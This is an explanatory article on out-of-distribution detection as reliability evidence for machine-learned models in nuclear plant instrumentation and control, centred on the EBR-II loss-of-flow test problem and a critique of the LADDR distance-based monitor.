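# Out-of-distribution detection as evidence for trusting machine learning in instrumentation and control systems

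## Machine-learned models in plant control, and data unlike their training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods judge whether an input to a machine-learned model resembles the model's training data (in-distribution) or does not (out-of-distribution). Engineers have proposed such checks for nuclear plants and other hazardous installations, where an operator or controller might act on a number from a learned model. The plan is to accept the model's output when the plant is in a state like those in the training data, and reject it otherwise.

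A machine-learned model would sit inside the plant's instrumentation and control (I&C) system, which consists of the sensors, logic and actuators that measure the plant's state and keep it within limits. In a reactor, the sensors read flows, pressures, temperatures and neutron levels. The logic compares the readings with set values, and the actuators move control rods, open valves or change pump speeds. If a reading crosses a safety limit, a protection system shuts the reactor down at once (a "scram"). In conventional I&C, people write the logic and others can check it line by line. A learned model instead gets its function from training, in which an algorithm adjusts many numerical weights until the outputs fit the examples. Chen, Bao and Dinh (2023) point out in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models* that nobody can fully verify the resulting function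 by inspecting the weights.

### What learned models do in a plant

Learned models can fill several roles in an I&C system. A virtual sensor estimates an unmeasured quantity from measured ones. A diagnostic model identifies which component has failed from a pattern of readings. A forecasting model predicts the plant's future state, and an advisory model ranks the actions available to the operator. The most direct role is control, where the model's output moves a valve or a rod without human intervention. Many proposals combine several of these roles in a digital twin, a model of a physical system that uses the system's live data to estimate or forecast its state.

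The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) places most proposed applications in the pilot phase. Some are already in use. One model predicts moisture carryover in boiling water reactors (water that leaves with the steam and can damage the turbine). Planners use its predictions to design core reloads and schedule operation. Some utilities now maintain equipment when its condition calls for it rather than at fixed intervals, and several plants use algorithms to sort reports of equipment problems by severity. In all these uses, a person has time to question the output before anything in the plant changes.

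The evidence for models used nearer the control room comes mostly from trials. The IAEA describes an aid that helps operators detect faults early. Its developers installed it on a full-scope simulator, where an assessment of crew performance gave positive results. The IAEA also describes neural networks that detect a faulty sensor and replace its reading with an estimate, which have been applied to the core-cooling sensors of an Egyptian research reactor. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics*, review digital twins that monitor a core's power distribution on-line, but they call the research somewhat fragmented and think the models need to generalise better.

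Using machine-learned models to control reactors is further off still. In the latest step, engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, which *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) describes as a first for the United States. The reactor, PUR-1, dates from 1962 and has had fully digital safety and control equipment since 2019. It is used for experiments and does not supply electricity to the grid. According to SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'*, an automated system made the adjustments in July 2026, and the researchers could refine it with an AI model that simulates the reactor. By that description, the learned model helped tune the automated system rather than control the reactor.

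### The loss-of-flow test problem

Much of the nuclear work on OOD checks relies on one test problem, from the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control (NAMAC) project. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes NAMAC as a system for advising the operators of advanced reactors.

NAMAC is a chain of digital twins. The diagnosis twin is a virtual sensor that estimates what the physical sensors cannot measure directly, mainly the peak fuel centreline temperature, which is the highest temperature along the middle of the fuel. A second twin lists the control actions that the plant's state and limits allow. The prognosis twin forecasts the plant's response to each action, and a fourth twin ranks the actions by their consequences and the user's preferences. After an action, a discrepancy checker compares the plant's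 state with the expected one. If the two differ by more than a set limit, the checker alerts the operator and recommends a scram. In simulation, Lin and colleagues found that NAMAC gave reasonable advice and kept the fuel below its temperature criterion when it operated within its training domain.

Every later step depends on the diagnosis twin. Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023), in *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, warn that if its reliability is not assessed accurately, the reactor may fail to scram in an accident and the system may recommend harmful actions. The discrepancy checker is of limited help for fuel temperature because it can only compare the diagnosis twin's estimate with the prognosis twin's forecast, and both are outputs of learned models. There is no measured value to check either one against, which is a good part of the reason for checking the inputs.

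The plant in the test problem is Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled fast reactor in Idaho that Argonne National Laboratory used to operate. Two primary pumps drive liquid sodium from a tank up through the core. The hot sodium collects in an upper plenum, passes through a pipe to a heat exchanger and returns to the tank. In the simulated accident pump 1 slows down, so less sodium reaches the core and the fuel heats up. Pump 2 may speed up to compensate. Chen and colleagues describe the speed of pump 1 during the slowdown by a straight line:

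ω₁(t) = ω₀ [1 − (1 − e) t / T₁]

Here ω₀ is the nominal speed, e the final speed as a fraction of nominal, T₁ the duration of the slowdown and t the time since it began. Different values of e and T₁ give different accidents.

Wang and colleagues' network takes twelve measurable quantities as inputs: three sodium flow rates, three plenum temperatures, the speed and head of each pump, the core's power and the heat exchanger's cooling power. Their simpler network also takes the rate of change of each, making 24 inputs. The output is the peak fuel centreline temperature. Chen and colleagues used the same problem to test a distance-based check. They cut the inputs to two, upper plenum temperature and total core flow, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 10 °C of the simulated temperature. They deliberately left their network poor so that the check would have errors to detect.

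In these studies, "correct" means agreeing with GOTHIC, the thermal-hydraulics code that generated the data. Wang and colleagues state that they treat its results as true and ignore their uncertainty. Earlier work compared the GOTHIC model with two tests on the real EBR-II and found good agreement for reactor power, reactivity feedback, pump flow and sodium temperatures at two points, but it did not report such agreement for fuel centreline temperature.

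### Training, test and operating data

Training data are the examples a model learns from. Test data are examples that developers hold back to score the finished model. Operating data are the sensor readings the model receives in service. Developers usually draw training and test data from the same pool, so a good test score is evidence mainly of how the model will perform on similar data. Chen and colleagues add that, in practice, the training data will never cover every situation the plant can produce, because nobody can simulate or record them all.

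Their first pool of data holds 1,024 simulated accidents in which pump 1 ends at between 51.6% and 100% of nominal speed. A tenth of these data were used for training and the rest for testing. The second pool holds 250 accidents in which the pump ends at between 0 and 38.7% of nominal speed. None of these were used for training. They represent operating data of a kind that the developers did not foresee.

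Wang and colleagues trained a network on 42 accidents in which pump 2 sped up to more than 130% of nominal, then tested it on three other sets. It did well on accidents with a similar response (137% and 141%). Errors were larger when pump 2 rose only to between 105% and 121%, and largest when pump 1 stopped altogether and pump 2 did not compensate. In the set with the weaker response, the network was accurate for the first part of each accident, because all the accidents begin from the same steady state with the same pump failure. It went wrong only after the histories diverged from those in the training set. Being OOD is therefore a property of the input at a given moment, and an accident can begin close to the training data and later move away from it.

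### What OOD input is, and what it is not

Several other problems look like OOD input but can occur with or without it. The table gives invented examples based on the two-input network, with a training range of 51.6% to 100% and every training accident starting at full power.

| Situation | Example | Is the input OOD? |
|---|---|---|
| Process anomaly that the training data cover | Pump 1 slows to 70% of nominal speed | No |
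| Process anomaly that they do not cover | Pump 1 stops | Yes, once the flow has fallen far enough |
| Healthy plant in an unfamiliar state | Operators run the reactor at half power for a planned test | Yes |
| Sensor fault | The plenum thermometer sticks at its normal reading while the flow falls | Yes, as a combination |
| Gradual drift | The flow meter reads slightly lower each month | Not at first |
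| Input outside the operational design domain | The designers specified the model for the loss of one pump, and both pumps slow together | Perhaps not |

A process anomaly is a departure of the plant from normal operation. The pump that slows to 70% is an accident and should trigger an alarm, but the network was trained on many similar accidents, so its estimate may be accurate. An OOD check would be working correctly if it did not flag this case. In the planned run at half power, by contrast, nothing is wrong with the plant, but the network has no relevant training data.

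A faulty sensor can give a false reading while the plant is operating normally. In the table's example of a stuck thermometer, the temperature and flow readings each occur in the training data, but never together. Because physical laws relate the inputs to one another, a set of readings can violate those laws even when every value is within its range. Wang and colleagues therefore declined to define coverage by the range of each input. Other sensor faults can produce false inputs that are in-distribution. If a thermometer reads a few degrees low during an accident, the readings can match a slightly milder accident that is in the training data.

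The last row concerns the operational design domain, the conditions under which the designers specify that a system will work, whether or not the training data cover them. If both pumps slow a little, the total flow and the plenum temperature may match those of an accident involving one pump. The two-input network would then receive values like those in its training data, but in a situation it was not designed for. A network that also read the two pump speeds would receive values unlike its training data, so whether an input counts as OOD depends partly on which quantities the model and the check use.

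### The regions inside the design domain

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a University of York survey of how such detection supports a safety argument, maps these overlaps as nested regions. The outermost region, W, is all the data that the world could present to the system. W contains C, the operational design domain, and C contains M, the part that the model has learned. Some of C lies outside M because the developers lacked data for it. M also contains areas, labelled B, where the model is wrong because of its structure or the way it was trained.

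Their example is a car that recognises European traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare European sign with few training images lies in C but outside M. A sign lies in B if the model failed to learn it because the developers tuned the model for the best overall score.

For the reactor, suppose the designers promise an estimate for any slowdown of pump 1. Accidents that end below 38.7% speed are then inside C and outside M, because the specification covers them but the training data do not. This problem also has pockets of type B, because the poor network of Chen and colleagues makes errors even on accidents from the pool that supplied its training data.

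The survey counts both the strip and the pockets as OOD with respect to the model. This is broader than the usual engineering definition, which covers only inputs unlike the training data. An input in the strip is far from the training examples, so comparing it with them can in principle detect it. An input in a pocket may have training examples all around it, in which case a check that measures only resemblance to those examples will pass it.

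### How the data can shift

The regions describe single inputs. Over months or years, the whole stream of operating data can also move away from the training data, and Hodge and colleagues distinguish the ways this happens. If x is the input and y is the quantity to predict, the distribution p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) describes how likely each value of y is for a given input.

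In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a reactor that used to run at full power may start to follow grid demand and run at part load at night. The physics that links flow and plenum temperature to fuel temperature has not changed, but the network now receives inputs that were rare or absent in training. The survey lists several causes, including changes in the environment, use of the system outside its intended domain, and sampling bias, where some data were too expensive or too dangerous for developers to collect. Data from severe reactor accidents fall into this last category.

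A concept shift is a change in the input-output relation: p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes. Suppose that after long irradiation the fuel conducts heat less well. The flow and the plenum temperature read as they always did, while the middle of the fuel runs hotter than the network predicts. (The survey also defines a label shift, in which the frequency of the values of y changes but each value still goes with the same inputs, as when high fuel temperatures simply become more common.)

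A pure concept shift does not change the distribution of the inputs, so no check that uses only the inputs can detect it. In many applications, the true values of y become available later, and the error can then be found. But if y is a fuel temperature that no sensor can measure, the true values are not available in normal operation.

Some sensor faults change the relation between the inputs and the correct output as well as the inputs themselves, so they don't fit neatly among the causes of covariate shift, where Hodge and colleagues list sensor faults. Their example of blurred camera images seems right for a picture of a stop sign, since the sign is still a stop sign. But a network that relies on a thermometer receives only the reading, and if the thermometer has drifted by 20 °C, the same reading now goes with a different fuel temperature.

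## What it means for a learned prediction to be reliable

An OOD check evaluates the input to a model, but an operator needs to know whether the resulting prediction is reliable. Engineers first defined reliability for equipment that wears out, and the definition needs adapting to fit a single output of a learned model.

### A definition made for pumps

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines an item as reliable if it can perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. This definition comes from an international standard.

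For a coolant pump, every part of this definition has a clear meaning. The requirement is a certain flow, and the conditions are a range of speeds and temperatures. Bearings wear and metal corrodes at rates that vary from one pump to the next, so the time to failure T is random. The reliability over a time t is the probability that the pump lasts longer than t:

R(t) = P(T > t)

If 1,000 pumps of one type enter service at the same time and 950 still deliver the required flow after a year, the one-year reliability is about 0.95. The five-year reliability will be lower because of wear.

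Software does not wear out. Chen and colleagues point out that the computer running it can fail, but engineers can replace the computer and run the same program on a new one. The program itself fails only because someone made a mistake in designing or writing it, and engineers call such failures systematic. The same input under the same conditions always gives the same output, so repeating a passed test adds no evidence. A defective program looks reliable until the conditions that trigger the defect arise. Chen and colleagues cite the Patriot missile battery that failed at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because of a software problem. An error in the battery's timekeeping grew with the hours since its last restart, so short runs did not expose it.

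There is a counter-view, which treats the inputs as the random part and leaves the program fixed. Let p(x) be the probability that the software meets input x in service, a distribution that software engineers call the operational profile. The probability of failure on one input is then a sum:

P(failure) = Σ p(x), taken over every x on which the program fails

Testers can estimate this sum without knowing where the defects are. Suppose they draw 3,000 inputs independently from the profile and the program handles all of them correctly. A program that failed on one input in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of passing (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. The claim holds only for that profile, and inputs that were very rare in it may become common if the program moves to another plant or the same plant has an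 accident.

A trained network with fixed weights is as repeatable as any other program, and Chen and colleagues raise the same objections to calling it reliable. Yet their first definition of reliability for learned models is the probability that new inputs come only from the training set, which is itself a statistical statement about a profile of inputs. They add that a model would be perfectly reliable if its inputs exactly repeated its training samples. This seems too strong, because the model may have been wrong on some of those samples and would repeat the same errors.

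### Where reliability sits among NIST's seven characteristics

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and places reliability within one of them. The last column of the table applies the list to an OOD check on the fuel-temperature network.

| Characteristic | What it concerns | What the check adds |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Whether the system meets the needs of its intended use, and keeps doing so | Run-time evidence that the inputs resemble the training data |
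| Safe | Whether the system endangers life, health, property or the environment | Nothing by itself, since the plant also needs a safe response to a rejection |
| Secure and resilient | Whether it withstands attacks and unexpected events | It may flag crude false readings, but not ones that an attacker chose to look familiar |
| Accountable and transparent | Whether people can find out how the system was built and who answers for it | At most a record of rejections |
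| Explainable and interpretable | Whether people can understand how an output came about and what it means | A reason for the rejection, but no account of how the model works |
| Privacy-enhanced | Whether the system protects people's identity and personal data | Nothing, and a check that stores the training data can make privacy harder to protect |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Whether the system treats people equitably | Nothing for a fuel temperature |

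NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, so evidence for it is useful, but out-of-distribution detection provides only part of that evidence. It bears mainly on the words "under given conditions" in the definition of reliability, because it tests whether the inputs still look as they did in training. Validation requires objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements of a specific use, which comparing inputs cannot provide. Accepting an estimate also does not make it more accurate, meaning closer to the true value. Robustness is the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, and a model has not shown it if the check has to reject its output whenever circumstances change.

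NIST is now revising the framework. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announces a companion profile for critical infrastructure that will use the same characteristics. One example is a plant-monitoring system that people watch for changes "outside verified regions of validity". Being inside a verified region is a higher standard than resembling the training data, because having data from a region does not verify that the model works there.

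### From an average to a single prediction

A test score averages a model's performance over many inputs, but an operator acts on one estimate at a time. *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Rios and colleagues, 2022) uses "pointwise reliability" to mean the degree of trust that a single prediction is correct. In its example, a classifier outputs a 0.89 probability that a patient has a tumour, and a separate assessment of whether to believe that classification gives it a reliability of 0.7.

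A temperature estimate is never exactly right, so "correct" needs a tolerance, such as the 10 °C of the loss-of-flow problem. If f(x) is the estimate and y the true temperature, the pointwise reliability at input x can be written as:

r(x) = P(|f(x) − y| ≤ 10 °C, given x)

Average accuracy is r(x) averaged over the profile p(x), so a region where inputs rarely fall has little effect on it, however badly the model performs there.

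Suppose a hypothetical network is correct on 9,900 of 10,000 test samples, an accuracy of 99%. In 100 of the samples, the core flow is between 84% and 85% of nominal, and 80 of the network's 100 errors are in those samples. Its accuracy is therefore 20% in that band and 99.8% everywhere else. If a pump slows and the flow settles at 84.5%, the operator will have a poor estimate for as long as the flow stays there, and could not have predicted this from the overall accuracy.

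### Density and local fit

In practice nobody knows r(x), least of all for a temperature that no sensor can reach. Nicora and colleagues describe an earlier method that adds each new case to the training set, retrains the model and distrusts the first prediction if the output changes much. Retraining for every reading would be slow, and it requires access to the training data. They prefer two principles, which they take from work by Saria and Subbaswamy (2019):

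- **Density:** is the new input close to the training samples?
- **Local fit:** was the model accurate on the training samples closest to the new input?

Nicora and colleagues accept a prediction only if it satisfies both density and local fit. In the invented example, the input at 84.5% flow satisfies density if the training data include plenty of samples at almost the same flow and plenum temperature. Suppose the network's errors on the five nearest samples are 4, 13, 15, 17 and 21 °C. Only one is within tolerance, so local accuracy is 20%, and the input fails on local fit because this is well below the 75% they require in one of their tests.

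Now suppose pump 1 stops and the flow drops to 45%, but the training data go no lower than 75%. The five nearest training samples all lie near 75%, and the network's prediction was within 3 °C for each of them. Local accuracy is therefore 100%, but the input fails on density because the samples are about 30 percentage points away. Every input has nearest training samples, however distant, and accuracy on distant samples is little evidence that the network will be accurate on the input itself.

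The band around 84.5% flow is type B, so a check on density alone would miss it. Chen and colleagues' relative reliability score depends mainly on density. Local fit can also mislead, because a flexible model can reproduce its training samples almost perfectly and still predict poorly between them. Nicora and colleagues allow for this by letting the neighbours come from a validation set, which is held-back data from the same distribution.

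The results also depend on what counts as "close". Nicora and colleagues set separate limits for each input and score density as 1 − mₓ/m, where m is the number of inputs and mₓ the number that fall outside their limits. They acknowledge that this ignores correlations between inputs. The score could therefore miss the stuck thermometer in the loss-of-flow example. *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (2019) instead measures closeness by how each training sample would shift the fitted model's parameters. In its one-input example, samples that would shift the parameters in similar directions can lie far apart on the input axis.

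### How well the two principles work

Nicora and colleagues tested their method on intensive-care records. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which patients would die in hospital. All the patients in training were men. They then applied the forest to 3,166 other patients, of whom 2,273 were women. Their published counts show no errors among the 1,424 predictions that satisfied both principles. When they accepted predictions according to the forest's own uncertainty instead, 129 of 2,139 were wrong, or 6%. (The counts for the two principles omit ten patients whose deaths the forest failed to predict. If all ten belong in the accepted set, its error rate is 0.7%.)

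These numbers make the method look somewhat better than it is. The forest was right about 2,689 patients, only one more than it would have got right by predicting survival for everyone. Of the accepted predictions, 1,416 were correct predictions of survival and only eight were correct predictions of death. The check seems to have picked out the patients who were easy to classify, and it rejected 1,265 correct predictions. It also accepted 44% of the predictions for women and 47% of those for men, a small difference given that the training data contained no women. This may not be a fault, since the forest did only slightly worse on women.

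The simulated test gives a clearer reason to look beyond the model's own uncertainty. When one class of data was deliberately shifted away from its position in training, the forest's uncertainty estimate marked most of the misclassified shifted samples as reliable.

Both experiments concern classification, but fuel temperature is continuous. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) applies the local-fit principle to weather forecasts by averaging the absolute errors at three neighbouring points. The forecasts flagged as lacking local fit had root-mean-square errors 0.6 to 1.5 times greater than average. This supports the principle for continuous outputs, but the flag does not provide a bound on the error of any single forecast.

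### Trustworthiness and the trust that users feel

A system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on for a stated use in its setting, whereas trust is an attitude of the person using it. An operator's confidence in an estimate has no effect on whether the estimate is right, even though NIST calls trustworthiness a social concept and people have to decide which measures and thresholds matter.

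In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, a study from Idaho National Laboratory, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) examined the user's perspective. They had built an application that diagnoses faults in a nuclear plant's circulating water pumps and displays the evidence for each diagnosis. They showed a reduced version to participants at a 2023 conference on nuclear instrumentation and collected 32 survey responses.

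Of the 32 respondents, 27 agreed or strongly agreed that the application displayed enough information for them to trust its recommendation, and none disagreed. Support was weaker on questions about making actual decisions. Eleven said they would be comfortable making decisions without fully understanding the algorithm, while nine would not and 12 were neutral. Only seven would trust the model over their own conclusion, while nine would not and 16 were neutral. Familiarity with machine learning made little difference to whether respondents trusted the recommendations.

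Walker and colleagues caution that the sample was small and probably included none of the maintenance and diagnostics operators for whom they designed the application. The survey also collected only opinions and did not test whether people could tell a correct diagnosis from a wrong one. It therefore provides evidence about how much respondents trusted the application, but hardly any about whether the application is trustworthy.

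The two can differ greatly when an input is far from the training data. Respondents based their trust partly on the model's confidence. Elsewhere in the same report, Walker and colleagues tested a random forest that predicts a motor's temperature on unusual inputs at various distances from the training data. Its 95% confidence intervals should have contained the true temperature 95% of the time, but they did so for 43% of the inputs in the nearest group and 4% of those in the farthest.

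One respondent planned to investigate the first time the model's output differed from their own judgement and, if the model proved right, to accept its output more readily afterwards. Passing that check gives an operator little reason to trust a learned model in an accident unlike any it was trained on, even though the same approach is a sensible way to build trust in a colleague. The early differences will probably arise in ordinary operation, where the training data are plentiful.

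## Scoring a prediction by its distance from the training data

Laplacian distributed decay for reliability (LADDR), a method by Chen and colleagues, scores each prediction from 0 to 1 by how close its input is to the training data. They call this score relative reliability. It is 1 when the input coincides with a stored training sample and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A run-time monitor, a component that accepts or rejects a model's output during operation, compares the score with a cut-off. If the score is too low, the monitor rejects the prediction and the plant uses a function that does not depend on the model.

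The method needs the training data and the model's output but not the network's weights, so it is model-agnostic. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that people can examine the training data and confirm that they are correct and represent the task. Each sample then counts as evidence, and a prediction with no samples near it has no evidence to support it. Chen and colleagues would reject such a prediction even if it were right.

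### From a distance to a score

For one variable and one training sample, the score is:

score = exp(−2D), with D = |x′ − x| / √β

Here x′ is the new value, x is the value in the training sample, and β sets how quickly the score falls (a larger β means a slower fall). The curve comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls exponentially on both sides. The height of the peak is 1/(2α), where α is the distribution's scale. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.5 so that the peak is 1, and this choice produces the 2 in the formula.

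With several variables, the squared differences add up under a square root:

D = √[(x₁′ − x₁)²/β₁ + (x₂′ − x₂)²/β₂ + …]

This has the form of the Mahalanobis distance, which statisticians normally scale by the spread and correlations of the data. In LADDR the user chooses each β instead, and the formula has no terms for correlation. The method can still detect unusual combinations of values because it measures distance to actual samples rather than to the limits of each variable. The score drops for the stuck thermometer because no stored sample combines its reading with a reduced flow. It also drops in a gap in the middle of the training data, which a range check would not detect.

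### Setting the decay rate

Few engineers could say what β should be for a sodium temperature. Chen and colleagues therefore let the user specify an "extrapolation diameter" γ for each variable, which is the full width of the curve at the height where the score has fallen to 0.2. Half of that width lies on each side of the training sample, so the score must be 0.2 at a distance of γ/2:

exp(−2 · (γ/2) / √β) = 0.2

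γ / √β = −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.609

β = γ² / (ln 0.2)²

If r is the radius γ/2 and d is the difference from the sample, the score simplifies to 0.2 raised to the power d/r.

Chen and colleagues' example has a training sample at 0.5 and a diameter of 0.36, which gives β ≈ 0.050. The score is 0.2 at a distance of 0.18 from the sample (at 0.32 and 0.68) and 0.5 at a distance of 0.18 × (ln 0.5 / ln 0.2) ≈ 0.078. A monitor with a cut-off of 0.5 would therefore accept values between about 0.42 and 0.58, a range less than half as wide as the stated diameter.

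Equation 4 in the paper uses the radius where the derivation uses the diameter, which makes β 0.0125, a quarter of the intended value. Every score is then the square of the intended one, so the score at the radius is 0.04 instead of 0.2, and the score falls to 0.5 at a distance of only 0.039. This is probably a slip, since Chen and colleagues' own example places the 0.2 level at the radius and a later version of the method uses the full width. But if their software followed the printed equation, it required training samples to be within half the distance that the published diameters suggest.

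### One sample or all of them

The paper is also unclear about which training samples the score depends on. Next to the formula, Chen and colleagues define x as the nearest training sample. A few lines later, they add up the curves of all the samples and call the sum the relative reliability of the prediction.

Suppose two training samples lie on either side of a new data point and each gives a score of 0.4. A monitor with a cut-off of 0.5 rejects the prediction if it uses only the nearest sample's score, but accepts it if it adds the two scores to get 0.8. A third sample at the same distance would bring the sum to 1.2, which is outside the scale, so a sum needs rescaling that the paper does not give. The two methods differ greatly in practice because each simulated accident supplies 2,000 samples, one per time step, and neighbouring time steps are nearly identical. Under a plain sum, sampling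 the same accident twice as often would roughly double the score without adding new evidence.

A second paper, *Application of Out-of-distribution Detection for Reliability Determination of Machine Learning Predictions* (Chen, Bao and Dinh, 2023), describes LADDR as comparing a new sample with the entire training set. This description fits both a sum over the training samples and a search for the nearest one.

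### Peril, degradation and ineptitude

A monitor can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a wrong prediction or reject a correct one. Let A and R stand for the numbers of accepted and rejected predictions, with a subscript c for correct and w for wrong. Chen and colleagues define three measures:

peril = A_w / (A_w + A_c)

degradation = R_c / (R_c + A_c)

ineptitude = (A_w + R_c) / (A_w + A_c + R_w + R_c)

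Peril is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, and degradation is the share of correct predictions that the monitor rejects. Widening the diameters usually raises peril and lowers degradation. Ineptitude is the share of all predictions that the monitor wrongly accepts or rejects. It gives a rejected correct prediction the same weight as an accepted wrong one, and few people would agree with that weighting for a reactor.

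Peril depends on the model as well as the monitor. If a monitor accepts everything, its peril is the model's error rate, so a peril of 5% could mean a good monitor on a bad model or a useless monitor on a fairly good one. Telling these apart requires the error rate before filtering, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

### The experiment and its counts

Chen and colleagues tested LADDR on their deliberately poor two-input network, with the 10 °C tolerance and a cut-off of 0.5, which they call arbitrary. They used two test sets, one from the same pool of accidents as the training data and the other from the more severe accidents they kept out of training.

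They publish the counts and the three measures. The last four rows of the table follow from the counts by arithmetic.

| | Trained kind | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 13,825 | 6,865 |
| Wrong, accepted | 635 | 400 |
| Correct, rejected | 931 | 3,783 |
| Wrong, rejected | 4,084 | 3,487 |
| Peril | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Degradation | 6.3% | 35.5% |
| Ineptitude | 8.0% | 28.8% |
| Wrong before filtering | 24.2% | 26.7% |
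| Share accepted | 74.2% | 50.0% |
| Share of wrong predictions rejected | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Share of rejected predictions that were correct | 18.6% | 52.0% |

On accidents like those in the training data, the monitor cut the error rate from 24% to 4.4% and lost few correct predictions. On more severe accidents it achieved a similar peril, but it rejected half of all predictions, and slightly more than half of the rejected ones were correct. By Chen and colleagues' own combined measure, the monitor did worse there than no monitor, since accepting every prediction would have given an ineptitude of 26.7%. They would argue that the rejected predictions lacked support in the training data and deserved rejection whether or not they were right, which is consistent but would often leave an operator in a severe accident without a correct temperature estimate.

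The error rates before filtering are also surprisingly close. If the severe accidents were very different from the training data, the network's error rate should have risen by more than two or three percentage points. One likely reason it didn't is that even severe accidents begin in familiar states. Another is that the network was inaccurate on all the data, including the training set, where Chen and colleagues' results imply that about 20% of its predictions were wrong. (With the settings that let no wrong prediction through, the monitor rejected 10.5% of the correct predictions. These rejections made up 8.5% of all predictions, so about 81% of all predictions were correct.) Most of the errors in both tests probably come from the network's failure to learn its training data rather than from OOD input.

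### The predicted temperature as a third variable

LADDR compares three variables with the training data: two inputs, the flow and the plenum temperature, and the fuel temperature that the network predicts. The true fuel temperature is unknown at run time, so LADDR uses the network's estimate when it looks for training samples that match on all three variables. A prediction can therefore score low because the inputs are unfamiliar, or because the inputs are familiar but the estimate disagrees with the fuel temperatures stored with them. Chen and colleagues point out the second possibility and present it as a strength.

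Including the predicted fuel temperature in the distance helps the monitor catch errors, but it weakens the experiment as evidence for OOD detection. The diameters found to minimise peril, degradation or ineptitude on the training set suggest how much the temperature contributed. The two inputs had the same diameter, 0.0254 in normalised units, in all three cases, while the diameter for fuel temperature was 0.064 for the lowest peril, 0.113 for the lowest degradation and 0.072 for the lowest ineptitude. With the lowest-peril setting, the monitor rejected every wrong prediction on the training set. Inputs from the training set can hardly be far from it, so most of those rejections must have come from the temperature.

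The monitor partly acts as a second predictor, though Chen and colleagues do not describe it this way. A nearest-neighbour predictor, which is about the simplest kind of machine learning, finds the stored sample whose inputs are closest to the new ones and returns that sample's output. Because the monitor accepts the network's estimate only when that estimate agrees with the temperatures stored for similar inputs, it in effect accepts only estimates close to what a nearest-neighbour predictor would give.

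If the network were replaced with a program that picks fuel temperatures at random, the monitor would reject most of the guesses because they would not match the stored temperatures for the current flow and plenum temperature. It would accept the occasional guess that did match. Where the stored samples are dense and the fuel temperature varies smoothly, nearly all the accepted guesses would be correct, so even the random program would have a low peril. A low peril therefore mainly shows that the stored data predict the temperature well, and is not evidence that the network is any good.

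Engineers often compare two estimates made in different ways, and agreement between a neural network and a table of stored cases is a reason to believe both. The comparison also catches some of the type B errors that a check on inputs alone would miss. But the network and the stored cases come from the same simulations. If GOTHIC miscalculates the fuel temperature, or the fuel has changed since the simulations were run, the two will agree on a wrong answer. When they disagree on familiar inputs, the stored temperature may well be the better estimate, but the monitor only rejects the network's estimate without reporting the stored one.

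Separating the two effects would require running the test again with the inputs alone and comparing both versions with a plain nearest-neighbour predictor. Chen and colleagues map the score for the inputs alone but give no counts. *Distance-based Analysis of Machine Learning Prediction Reliability for Datasets in Materials Science* (2023) offers some outside support for leaving the prediction out. It combines the distance between inputs with the local density of samples, and reports that this effectively separated accurate predictions from poor ones on several small data sets. Those tests used support vector regression, a different kind of model, and they don't show how much of LADDR's gain would remain without the prediction.

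### Other limits of the test

The 19,475 and 14,535 predictions in the table cover about 1% and 3% of the accidents held back for testing, which contain roughly 1.8 million time steps of the trained kind and 500,000 of the more severe kind. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they chose these points. If they took more from the early part of each accident, when the plant is still close to normal, the results would differ from those for the later part. They also do not say whether they split the trained kind by whole accidents or by single time steps. If they split it by time steps, most test points would have a training sample from the same accident a moment before or after them.

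Three variables is also very few. Chen and colleagues note that most training sets have many more, and they planned to test LADDR with ten or so. One difficulty is that the formula combines the differences in all variables, so small differences in many variables can lead to a rejection. If a new point differs from the nearest training sample by a fifth of the radius in each of three variables, the score is 0.57 and the monitor accepts the prediction. With ten variables, the score falls to 0.36 and the monitor rejects it. An engineer could widen all the diameters to compensate, but then a large error in one variable would lower the score less.

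The simulated data also lacked the noise of real instruments. Chen and colleagues limit LADDR to memoryless models, whose output depends only on the current input. A model that reads the last few minutes of data would need a way to measure the distance between two histories, and LADDR does not provide one.

### The 2024 successor

*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an Idaho National Laboratory report, describes a revised method called Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation (DARE). It averages the scores of the N nearest training samples. If the three nearest samples score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.47 and the monitor rejects the prediction, although it would have accepted it based on the nearest sample alone. Averaging is meant to stop a single odd training sample from getting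 a prediction accepted. The decay rate now uses the full width (renamed the interpolation length), as in the derivation above. Users can also choose among five shapes for the curve, none of which was clearly best in preliminary tests.

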